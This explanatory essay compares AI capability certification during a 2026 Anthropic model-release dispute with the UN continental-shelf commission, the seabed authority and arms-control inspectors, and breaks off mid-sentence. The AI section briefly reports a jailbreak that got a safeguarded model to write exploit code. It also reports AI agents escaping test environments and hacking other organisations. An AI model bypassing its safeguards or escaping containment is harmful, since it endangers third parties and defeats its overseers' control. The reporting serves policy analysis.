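# Scientific bodies that certify AI capabilities without deciding who may deploy the systems

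## What it means to certify a capability without deciding who may deploy it

Several institutions, some working and some only proposed, determine what an AI system can do or check the evidence that it is safe, but have no say in whether its developer may release it. The developer, a government, or the parties to a contract make that decision. International law has older bodies of this kind. A United Nations commission, for example, examines how far a coastal state's continental shelf extends and leaves neighbouring states to settle boundary disputes between themselves. Whether the same division can work for AI depends on which tasks belong to the certifying body and which belong to whoever decides on release. A dispute from the summer of 2026 involved most of these tasks.

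On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one large language model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with added safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block requests on subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners who defend widely used software. Anthropic wrote at the launch that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". In April it had said that it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

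Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, on grounds of national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It obeyed the order but disputed it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, but the company understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 around its safeguards. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He did not say whether Europeans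 should have the model. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique.

Most of the technical detail in this story comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how it came out.

### Four acts between a test and a release

The developer and the two governments were all talking about release, but they disagreed at different points. Getting from a laboratory test to a lawful product takes four steps, which people often treat as one: measuring what the model can do, finding that it crosses a threshold, judging whether the risk is acceptable, and authorising or forbidding release.

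Evaluators measure a dangerous ability by running a capability evaluation. They choose a harmful activity, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, and write tasks that stand in for it. They run the model on those tasks under stated conditions (which tools it has, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on) and compare its scores with those of older models or human experts. The conditions can matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Opus 4.8, on tests of skills like writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5 but performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers hand cyber requests over to that older model. A statement that "the model" excels at exploits is therefore true or false depending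 on which product it refers to.

Anthropic did much of this measuring itself, with help from outside testers such as the British government's AI Security Institute. A technical body, by contrast, is an expert institution of any legal form whose task is to establish facts. Its statements of fact are called findings. One finding might be that a model completed a given kind of cyberattack under given conditions.

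A test score has no consequences until someone attaches them. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a rule or commitment requires some action. Anthropic's safety policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. The company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It added that the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. No single test can establish that a model has reached CB-2. People have to weigh many results against the threshold's wording, and two competent groups could reach different conclusions.

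Certification is more formal than an ordinary finding. A technical body declares that a system meets a stated criterion, and others may rely on the declaration. In June 2026, no such criterion existed for the matter in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The company has since begun drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

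Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed one set of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch and added the new cyber classifier within the month, so a certificate issued on 9 June would no longer have fully described the product by 1 July. Partly for this reason, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that evaluators should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one point in time.

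### Judging the risk

A model may be able to do something dangerous and still pose a tolerable risk, if safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. One way to argue this is with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. If the setting changes, the argument has to start again, so a case for giving Mythos 5 to a few vetted defenders would not cover giving it to the public.

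Anthropic's public defence of Fable 5 fits this form well enough. Its main claim is that general release carries risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Three other claims support it: that the classifiers stop most dangerous requests, that ways around them are either narrow or require extensive resources to find, and that monitoring catches attacks that get through. The evidence includes thousands of hours of attempts by company staff, the US and British governments and private firms to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities at once.

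The evidence behind the government's order concerned the second of those claims. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

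Nobody seems to have denied that the bypass worked, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government acted on the opposite view. Better measurement might have narrowed the disagreement, especially if both sides had seen the comparison with other models before 12 June. It might not have ended it, because one side could accept every measurement and still want a wider margin of safety.

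A risk estimate can also change for reasons other than a new capability score. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low" for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

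### Who may release a model

Authorisation is a legal decision that permits an act such as releasing a model. The US government made several such decisions in June. It imposed the ban on the 12th, allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on the 26th, and lifted all the controls on the 30th. In the meantime, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, examined both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but lifting the controls still took a separate decision.

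These decisions took away and then restored a deployment right, which is the legal freedom or permission to release or use an AI system in a given market. In most places, developers have that freedom by default until a law or an order removes it. In the United States, the default is explicit in an executive order on AI and security that President Trump signed ten days before the ban. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models (Alston & Bird, 2026). It also directs the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order therefore provides for a threshold without requiring a licence for models that reach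 it. When the government wanted to stop Fable 5, it used export controls.

European Union law also lets developers release most systems, subject to duties, and bans a few kinds outright. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market a system that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). For such a ban, a technical body needs to do little more than determine what a system produces. General-purpose models such as Fable 5 raise harder questions, because defenders and attackers can use the same ability.

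Three kinds of dispute can arise over the right to deploy a system. The most familiar is between a company and a state, as in June. A similar dispute may follow in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies over incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information.

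States can also disagree over who gets access. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a pointed version of the European objection to the June order, which sorted people by nationality and ignored the threat they posed. The order did not apply to American cybercriminals. No evaluation of Fable 5 could have answered that objection, because it was not about Fable 5's capabilities.

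The third kind of dispute is between parties to a contract. Two companies can agree that their rights to a system will change once it reaches some level of ability, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work). They may then disagree about whether the system has reached that level, with no regulator involved.

### Risk assessment and risk management

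Decades earlier, regulators of long-term health hazards, such as toxic chemicals, had also struggled to separate scientific questions from decisions about what to permit. The classic attempt to separate them is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. It distinguishes risk assessment, estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, deciding what to do about it.

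The committee defined assessment narrowly. In a passage quoted in guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2015), it assigned to management the study of how people perceive risks, the comparison of risks under different regulatory strategies, and the analysis of a rule's economic and social effects. By that definition, a scientist who asks whether banning one solvent would push factories towards a worse one is already doing management. Anthropic's comparison with other models involves both assessment and management, because it uses a measurement, that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce the exploit, to argue that Fable 5 should stay on sale, which is a management question.

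The EPA endorsed the distinction in 1984 and later relied on it in writing its guidelines. A retrospective in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) stresses that the 1983 report was mostly about procedure. The report recommended that agencies publish written risk assessments before making regulatory decisions, have outside scientists review them, and follow uniform guidelines. A single agency could do all of this while both assessing risks and regulating them. The 1983 report recommended a conceptual distinction between the two jobs. The bodies that now certify facts about AI while others decide on release take the distinction much further by putting the jobs in different institutions.

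Measuring a capability and finding that it crosses a threshold belong broadly to assessment, while authorising deployment belongs to management. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder to classify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in splitting the work into stages. An organisation first sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, evaluates the results against the criteria, and reduces any risk that is too high. In this scheme, a technical body that reports a crossed threshold is applying a limit that someone else set, although whether facts and values separate so neatly in practice is disputed.

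### Why divide the work, and what might go wrong

One reason to separate certification from deployment decisions is credibility. An evaluator that gains nothing from a release, and cannot grant or refuse one, has less reason to distort its results and is a less useful target for lobbying. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, an arrangement that led the public to lose trust in the ratings. They also doubt that allied governments would readily accept an American body with industry funding as an arbiter of international standards.

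Rivals can sometimes agree on facts while they disagree about rights. In June, Washington and Brussels both held that models of this class raise serious cybersecurity concerns, but they differed over who should bear the restrictions. Competing companies are now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, and they could give a technique the same score without agreeing on what any of them should do about it.

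Supporters can also point to speed. A body that has no power to forbid anything doesn't need a licensing law, so a government or a group of companies can set it up sooner. Its evaluators can report on a new model while jurisdiction is still in dispute.

The main worry is that a technical body's report may not affect deployment. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no industry standards or wider system of accountability exist to turn assessment results into changes in how companies deploy their models. The American executive order pairs its classified threshold with a voluntary framework. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", which would require someone with a legal duty to take those facts into account. Without such a duty, a developer can release a model without breaking any rule, even just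 after a technical body has reported that the model has a dangerous ability.

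## The UN commission on continental shelf limits

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives legal weight to scientific findings about the seabed but keeps the scientists out of the decisions that follow. Every coastal state has exclusive rights to the oil, gas, minerals and bottom-dwelling life of its continental shelf. These rights extend at least 200 nautical miles (about 370 km) from baselines that mostly follow the low-water line along the coast, and further where the submerged edge of the continent lies further out. The seabed past the shelf's outer limit belongs to no state. The treaty calls it the Area, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there.

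A state that measures its own continental shelf has a reason to overstate its extent, because in the open ocean every extra mile comes out of the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS) checks where the shelf ends. It doesn't grant rights to the seabed, because a state already has rights over its shelf, whether or not it has ever claimed them.

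### From submission to binding limits

The United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*, the part of the treaty that creates the Commission, reserves all 21 seats for experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography (the charting of the sea floor), so a lawyer without that expertise cannot serve. The treaty's member states elect the experts for five years by a two-thirds majority, with at least three from each region. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission's *Rules of Procedure* (2008) forbid them to take instructions from any government. Yet the government that nominated a member pays that member's expenses, which is in tension with the independence that the rules require.

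A state that thinks its shelf extends past 200 miles has ten years from joining the treaty to submit its proposed limits and the data behind them. The Commission may advise the state beforehand, at the state's expense. After the state submits its claim, the UN Secretary-General publishes a summary with charts and coordinates so that other states can respond. At least three months later, the state presents its case, and the Commission normally appoints seven of its members as a subcommission. Nationals of the state and members who helped it prepare its claim can't serve on the subcommission, but they may take part when the full Commission considers the case.

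The subcommission examines the data, puts written questions to the state's experts and drafts recommendations. The full Commission can amend the recommendations and needs a two-thirds majority to approve them. It then sends them to the state, which draws the limits itself under its national procedures. Limits the state draws "on the basis of" the recommendations become final and binding.

This last step gives the recommendations their force. The Commission cannot stop a state from proclaiming a wider shelf, but other states then have no duty to treat the wider limit as settled. A favourable recommendation does not complete the process either. In August 2026, the United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS*, a table of every case, showed recommendations on 35 first submissions. It recorded that the state had deposited charts of its final limits in only eleven of those cases.

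A state that disagrees with the recommendations can make a new or revised submission "within a reasonable time". Annex II provides no appeal to a court and sets no maximum number of attempts, so the exchange can in principle continue indefinitely, and the limit stays provisional throughout. Russia, the first state to file, made its claim in December 2001 and received recommendations six months later. It has since made four partial revised submissions. The one on the Arctic Ocean, filed in August 2015, was before the Commission until February 2023, and another, on the Arctic's Gakkel Ridge, is still pending.

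### How Article 76 fixes the edge

The scientific test in Article 76 of the convention starts from the foot of the continental slope, roughly where the steep flank of the continent meets the flatter deep sea floor. The article defines the foot as the point at the base of the slope where the gradient changes most, unless there is evidence to the contrary. From there a state may measure outwards either up to 60 nautical miles, whatever the seabed is made of, or to the furthest point where the sedimentary rock is at least 1% as thick as the distance back to the foot.

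Suppose the foot of the slope lies 250 miles from the baselines. The 60-mile formula extends the shelf to 310 miles without a sediment survey. The state wants to claim a point 340 miles out, 90 miles beyond the foot. Ninety nautical miles is 166.7 km, so the sediment there must be at least 1.667 km thick. If it is, the state gains 30 miles.

Article 76 also sets an outer cap, normally 350 miles from the baselines. The point at 340 miles is within it. A point 110 miles beyond the foot would lie 360 miles out and exceed the cap, however thick the sediment was. The state could then try the alternative cap, which is 100 miles beyond the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep. The state draws the outer limit of its shelf by joining the qualifying points with straight lines, each no longer than 60 miles.

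The arithmetic is easy, but the measurements are harder. Surveyors find the thickness of sediment by sending sound into the seabed and timing the echoes, then convert the times into depths using an estimate of how fast sound travels through the rock. If a survey measures 1,750 metres of sediment at the 340-mile point, give or take 10%, the true thickness could be anywhere from 1,575 to 1,925 metres, so the point might pass or fail. Article 76 sets no limit on this uncertainty, though the Commission's guidelines have a section on the sources and size of such errors. The experts therefore have to judge how good the evidence must be, even though the treaty supplies the formula and the percentage.

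### Disputed seabed and the consent rule

Delineation, which establishes how far one state's shelf extends seaward, is separate from delimitation, which draws the boundary between two states' shelves. If two states face each other across 600 miles of sea and each can prove that its shelf extends 340 miles, their shelves overlap by 80 miles. The Commission could confirm both measurements without contradicting itself, but the two states would have to negotiate how to divide the 80 miles or take the matter to a court.

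Two provisions of the treaty separate the Commission's work from the settling of boundaries between states. Article 76(10) makes the whole article, including the Commission's procedure, "without prejudice" to the delimitation of the shelf between neighbouring or facing states. Under a without-prejudice clause, a finding on one question does not affect the parties' legal positions on another. Article 9 of Annex II is worded as an instruction that the Commission's actions "shall not prejudice" matters relating to boundaries.

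The Commission then wrote its own procedure for disputes, which it adopted in 1998 as Annex I to its rules. Rule 46 repeats the instruction in Article 9 and sends disputed submissions to that annex. Paragraph 5(b) of the annex is another without-prejudice clause, under which neither submissions nor recommendations affect the position of states in a land or maritime dispute. Paragraph 5(a) goes further, providing that the Commission "shall not consider and qualify" a submission from any state involved in such a dispute unless all the states in the dispute consent beforehand. The changes the Commission made to its rules in 2024 concerned internal procedures and working arrangements, according to a speech by its chair that the United Nations published that year.

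In practice, a diplomatic note asserting that a dispute exists is enough to trigger paragraph 5(a), according to Tran (2022), in *The Approach of the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*. Somalia stopped the review of a submission Yemen filed in March 2009 by stating that their shelves might overlap, although Somalia did not yet have the evidence to know how far its own shelf extended. An international court would not accept a merely potential dispute. Yemen's submission eventually moved forward, and the UN table now shows a subcommission set up for it in early 2026.

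The rules let a claimant in a dispute submit the undisputed part of its shelf first and the rest later, without being barred by the ten-year deadline. Neighbours can also submit jointly and settle the boundary between them later.

Malaysia and Vietnam made a joint submission in May 2009 for the southern part of the South China Sea, where other states also had claims. Over the next two years, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam exchanged ten diplomatic notes about sovereignty over the Spratly Islands and North Borneo, and China's claim to the waters inside its "nine-dash line". Malaysia and Vietnam told the Commission that their submission was without prejudice to boundaries and asked that nobody invoke paragraph 5(a). Seventeen years later, the Commission has not set up a subcommission for it. Malaysia filed a further claim of its own in 2019, which drew 28 notes and letters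 from eleven states, some as far away as Germany.

The Commission examined only part of Argentina's April 2009 submission, which covered a long stretch of the Atlantic margin. It left out the seabed around the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), which Britain holds and Argentina claims, and the seabed off Antarctica. It adopted recommendations on the rest in March 2016. Argentina sent in a partial revised submission that October, and the Commission answered within five months. Britain's own 2009 submission for the Falklands has never gone to a subcommission.

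The Commission reached a different compromise on Japan's claim to continental shelf around Okinotorishima, a group of tiny islands in the Pacific. China and South Korea objected that the islands are only rocks, which have no continental shelf under Article 121 of the convention. The Commission acknowledged that it had no authority to interpret Article 121. It still examined the whole submission, but put off approving the part that depended on the islands.

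### Does the rule give rivals a veto?

Tran works at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, and paragraph 5(a) has delayed Vietnam's own claims. By June 2021, according to Tran, the rule had applied to 61 of 101 submissions. The Commission went ahead with 35 of the 61 because the other states consented. It postponed 20 and examined only the undisputed parts of six.

The case against the rule starts with the treaty's text. Under Article 76(8), the Commission "shall make recommendations", and nothing in the convention allows it to decline because a neighbour objects. Paragraph 5(a) therefore gave the Commission a right not to act and other states a right to stop it, neither of which is in the treaty. The claimant loses its only route to final limits for reasons unrelated to its science. The rest of the world also loses, because where the shelf faces the open ocean, nobody can say for certain where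 the Area begins.

Tran adds that the rule is unnecessary for ordinary boundary disputes because Article 76(10) already protects the neighbouring state. Limits that are final for everyone else do not bind a state whose own shelf overlaps. The Commission makes recommendations to one state at a time and does not draw boundaries between states. Andrew Serdy, another scholar of the law of the sea, similarly reads Article 9 to mean that nothing the Commission does can prejudice a boundary as long as it keeps to its technical task.

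Others doubt that a legal disclaimer is enough. Alex Oude Elferink reads Article 9 as a duty to ensure that no prejudice results, which would be pointless if prejudice were impossible. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, publishes a similar argument that if the treaty orders the Commission not to prejudice boundaries, its actions must be able to do so. A state that entered boundary talks with an approved map would have an advantage over a neighbour that was still surveying, even if the map carried a disclaimer.

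The rule's defenders also have a point that geologists can't determine who has sovereignty over the Falklands. Either Britain or Argentina does, and only that state is "the coastal state" to which the Commission owes recommendations. Geologists also can't determine whether the islands of Okinotorishima are legally rocks, and if they are, there is no shelf to measure. Tran accepts this part of the defence and quotes Busch in support of it. Busch goes further, arguing that the Commission has no function in disputes at all, so its duty to make recommendations stops where a dispute begins.

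States saw a draft of the rule before the Commission adopted it, and none objected. In the more than twenty years since, no state has challenged the rule itself, not even those whose claims it has stopped. Malaysia and Vietnam complained only about its use against them. France even endorsed its application when Canada blocked a French claim off Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. Tran thinks this silence probably amounts to agreement on how to interpret Article 9. States may instead have stayed silent out of self-interest, since any coastal state might one day want to block a neighbour.

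Under his proposed reform, the Commission would go ahead where neighbours disagree only about a boundary. It would wait where it cannot do its job until someone settles the dispute, as with sovereignty over land or the status of an island. The objecting state would have to explain why its dispute is of the second kind. The obvious difficulty is that a panel of scientists would have to judge that explanation, although the rules already let them consult outside specialists.

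On the evidence so far, "veto" is accurate for sovereignty disputes but somewhat too strong for boundary disputes. Most states consent when only a boundary is at stake, and India, Indonesia, Mexico, Portugal and several others have cited the treaty's safeguard, Article 76(10), when doing so. The safeguard reassures states that were willing to cooperate anyway, but it has not reassured China in the South China Sea, where ownership of the islands matters much more than the outer limit.

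### Courts and the outer shelf

If a boundary dispute blocks the Commission, the Commission and the court asked to settle the boundary could end up waiting for each other. The court can divide an overlap only if it knows there is one, and finding out how far each shelf extends is the Commission's job.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg that the convention created, faced this problem in 2012 in the case between Bangladesh and Myanmar. The Commission had postponed both countries' submissions because of their dispute. The tribunal observed that if it also declined to act, the parties might never benefit fully from their rights, so it extended the boundary past 200 miles. It could do so because neither side disputed the geology. A very thick layer of sediment covers practically the whole floor of the Bay of Bengal, so under the 1% formula both countries clearly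 had a shelf beyond 200 miles. The tribunal added that it would have hesitated if there had been significant uncertainty about whether the area had a continental margin.

The tribunal was careful not to do the Commission's work. It drew a boundary between two neighbouring countries but did not decide where either country's shelf ends towards the open ocean. Both countries still need the Commission's recommendations for that.

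Four years later, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to decide whether a state may ask for a boundary before the Commission has reported. Nicaragua wanted the court to divide an outer shelf between itself and Colombia. Colombia objected that without a recommendation there was nothing to divide. The judges split eight to eight in 2016, and the president's casting vote let the case go ahead. The majority held that delimitation is distinct enough from delineation for a court to delimit a shelf that has not yet been delineated. The court also remarked that the Commission had set up its dispute procedures "in accordance with" Article 9, which gave the defenders of paragraph 5(a) some judicial support. The court left those words out when it returned to the subject in Somalia's 2017 case with Kenya.

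Nicaragua eventually lost on a point of law rather than on geology. Before hearing the scientific evidence, the ICJ asked both sides to argue whether a state's outer shelf can extend to within 200 miles of another state's coast. In July 2023 the court ruled, by thirteen votes to four, that it cannot under customary international law (law that arises from the consistent practice of states). Nicaragua's whole claim lay within that distance of Colombia, so the thickness of the sediment no longer mattered. As evidence of the custom, the court cited states' submissions to the Commission, most of which stop short of other countries' 200-mile zones. States had written those submissions to prove facts about the seabed, but the court used them as evidence of what states thought they were entitled to claim.

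The case between Mauritius and the Maldives shows a limit to the courts' willingness to draw boundaries beyond 200 miles. A special chamber of the Hamburg tribunal drew the two countries' boundary inside 200 miles in April 2023. Beyond that, Mauritius had to show that its continental margin continued under the sea to the disputed area, and it proposed three routes along the sea floor. The chamber rejected one on legal grounds because it ran through the Maldives' own 200-mile shelf. The two countries' experts disagreed about the others. The chamber found significant uncertainty, declined to appoint its own expert and drew no boundary beyond 200 miles. It was also concerned that a mistake could cut into the Area, in which every state has an interest.

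A court will go ahead without the Commission when the science is undisputed or a legal rule makes it irrelevant. The court stops when the science is both decisive and disputed, which is when a finding from the Commission would be most useful. Mauritius and the Maldives are now in this position. The Maldives filed its submission in 2010 and Mauritius filed one for the northern Chagos region in 2022, but neither submission has a subcommission. If the two governments want the question settled, they can both consent to a review under paragraph 5(a). The treaty gives nobody else the power to refer the question to the Commission.

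### Legal questions and closed doors

Critics also accuse the Commission of going beyond measurement into legal interpretation. Jiménez García-Carriazo (2026), in *Submissions to the commission on the limits of the continental shelf*, notes that some submissions require it to interpret matters beyond geophysics. Article 76 makes this hard to avoid. It excludes the deep ocean floor "with its oceanic ridges" from the shelf. A "submarine ridge" can be part of the shelf, but only out to 350 miles. A "submarine elevation" that is a natural component of the continental margin, such as a plateau or a bank, may use the more generous alternative limit. Geologists do not sort underwater mountains into these three categories, and the treaty doesn't define them, so the Commission has to interpret the terms to classify a feature such as the Gakkel Ridge.

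Tran considers it legitimate for the Commission to interpret Article 76, because it must apply the article, and he would extend that to other provisions it needs for its work. Paragraph 5(a) is a harder case, because there scientists made a rule about when the treaty's own procedure stops. The rules also let members vote on whether the Commission is competent to adopt a proposal. When members have doubts about the law, they can ask the UN's chief lawyer. In 2005 they asked whether a state may significantly change its proposed limits during a review, which affects every state that has relied on the published coordinates. The lawyer's opinion is among the documents in the United Nations' *Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*.

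Outsiders mostly can't see how the Commission interprets the law, which makes its role as interpreter matter more. Under its rules, meetings are private unless the members decide otherwise, and records list only the topics and the results of votes. A state may classify any of its unpublished data as confidential. Members must then read the data in a designated room, with a UN official present and a register of who looked at what, and they may not copy it. They must keep it confidential even after leaving office.

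States have decent reasons to want secrecy. Surveys of the deep seabed are expensive, and the results can interest oil companies and navies. Without secrecy, some states would hand over less data, and any body certifying AI models for several governments would face the same problem. But the secrecy makes it difficult to challenge a finding. A neighbouring state sees the summary, the charts and the proposed coordinates, but not the confidential survey data, so it can't check whether the sediment really is 1,667 metres thick. It also has no right to be heard on the science. The Commission's published summaries of its recommendations help, but they don't let another geologist redo the work, and a limit meant to be permanent ought to withstand that kind of check.

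### The queue

For many states, the bigger problem is the wait. In August 2026, the UN table listed 98 first submissions and eleven revised ones. It showed recommendations for 35 of the first submissions. The Commission approved a 36th, Mauritius's claim around the island of Rodrigues, on 30 July, too late for the table. Maritimafrica's *Mauritius* (2026) gives the area as 147,000 square kilometres, well over the land area of Greece. Mauritius had filed the claim in May 2009, and the subcommission had been working on it since 2014.

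Of the other 62 first submissions, 13 are before a subcommission and 49 have not been assigned one. Disputes are holding up some of the 49, but many are just in line. Only two of the 11 revised submissions are still waiting.

The deadline produced much of the queue. Member states agreed that the ten years for the many states that had joined the convention early would run from 13 May 1999, when the Commission adopted its guidelines. As a result, 34 submissions arrived between February and 12 May 2009. The Commission, which works part-time and had until then received about two a year, could not keep up. From the start of 2023 to July 2026 it adopted about ten sets of recommendations, including those on revised submissions. At that pace, it would need more than twenty years to clear the submissions it already has, even if all the blocked ones received the necessary consent immediately.

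The commission has tried to work faster. The 2008 rules allowed three subcommissions to work at once, and there are now nine. Since 2025 the commission has held three five-week sessions a year, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. It is still short of money and people. The Pacific news agency PINA reported that UN budget decisions and a cash crisis came up at the early 2026 session. New Zealand has told the other member states, in its foreign ministry's *Meeting of States Parties*, that a single vacant seat was slowing the work and making it harder to reach the quorum of fourteen members.

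Bangladesh filed its submission in 2011, took its boundary disputes with its neighbours to international courts, amended the submission to fit the judgments and presented it again in March 2022. It still has no subcommission. Bangladesh has told other states at the United Nations that preparing the submission was a heavy expense for one of the world's least developed countries, and that it is deeply disappointed. The consent rule in paragraph 5(a) held Bangladesh up at first, but since then the commission's shortage of capacity has been enough on its own to delay the case.

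### The Seabed Authority's mixed commission

Beyond the outer limit, lawyers and scientists serve together under the same treaty on the Legal and Technical Commission, which advises the International Seabed Authority (ISA) on mining in the Area. The ISA's Council, a body of 36 states, elects the commission's 41 members for five years. ISA's *The Legal and Technical Commission* lists the fields they may come from, including mineral exploration and processing, oceanography, protection of the marine environment, and economic or legal matters. ISA's *Meet the members of the Legal and Technical Commission* includes a career diplomat from Argentina who specialises in the law of the sea, an officer from the Dominican navy's operations centre, and a member from Trinidad and Tobago with degrees in environmental science.

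The ISA's Legal and Technical Commission reviews applications to explore the seabed, drafts regulations and checks on contractors. It also helps decide how much harm is acceptable. An expert group has been drafting environmental threshold values, which would limit effects such as the sediment clouds that mining machines stir up. According to ISA's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026), the next steps are 90 days of public consultation on the draft, a review by the commission, and a recommendation to the Council in 2027. Setting a limit on sediment requires both a biological estimate of how a given amount affects animals on the sea floor and a judgement about how much of that damage to allow.

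The Legal and Technical Commission includes lawyers, so it doesn't have to set a case aside whenever it raises a legal question. It is also much closer to the final decision than the CLCS is. When it recommends approving a plan for exploration, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its interest groups, such as the large consumers of minerals and the states that mine them on land. The CLCS has no comparable power over states, but governments can more easily separate the science in its recommendations from the legal questions. A government can accept its measurement of a shelf and still contest the boundary. When the Legal and Technical Commission endorses a mining plan, a government that trusts the science but rejects the legal reasoning can only vote for or against the whole recommendation.

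## Weapons inspectors: reporting facts and naming violations

Inspectors who work under arms treaties report on acts that governments often carried out in secret, so even a plain statement of fact can amount to an accusation. If chemists find a nerve agent in a bomb crater and only one side in the war has aircraft, readers can infer which side dropped the bomb.

Three international organisations differ in how far they go beyond reporting facts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) records signals that might come from nuclear explosions and leaves each government to decide what they mean. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations. In Syria, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)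 could at first report only whether chemicals had been used as weapons. Since 2018, OPCW staff have also had the task of naming who was responsible, once investigators have established that such an event took place.

| | Who establishes the facts | Who decides whether a state broke the rules | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | The data centre, plus inspectors once the treaty is in force | Each state for itself; the Executive Council after an inspection | The conference of member states, which can also go to the UN |
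| IAEA | Inspectors and the Director General | The Board of Governors | Mainly the UN Security Council |
| OPCW | The secretariat, which in Syria also names those responsible | The Executive Council and the conference of member states | The conference, which can also go to the UN |

### Nuclear tests: signals without a verdict

The 1996 test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO runs a network of stations to detect violations. They record tremors in the ground and sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive material. By early 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were working.

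The stations send their data to the International Data Centre, where computers and analysts combine the signals into a list of events, each with an estimated location and a margin of error. They then compare each event with standard criteria and screen out those that look like earthquakes, mining blasts or anything else that isn't nuclear. An event that isn't screened out may still be harmless, and the member states make the final judgement about what it was. Under the protocol printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the lists are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event".

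The seabed treaty uses a similar clause to keep geologists' findings from affecting boundaries. The test-ban treaty goes further. A government can ask the data centre to run the government's own screening criteria or to help identify the source of a particular event, and the treaty counts the result as the government's product. The government therefore has to present any conclusion that a rival has tested a bomb as its own, even though international staff may have done nearly all the work behind it.

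North Korea's nuclear tests posed little difficulty for this arrangement. The network detected all six that the country declared between 2006 and 2017. A large enough conventional explosion produces much the same tremor as a small nuclear device, so the direct proof comes from radioactive gas that leaks out of the ground. A station in Japan detected radioactive xenon 55 days after the February 2013 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test. That gap hardly mattered, because North Korea had announced the explosion itself.

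A harder dispute arose in February 2026, when a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, alleged at an international conference that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to StratPost's *U.S. Says China Tested Nuke Week After Galwan Clash*, he also accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock and the explosion looks smaller than it was.

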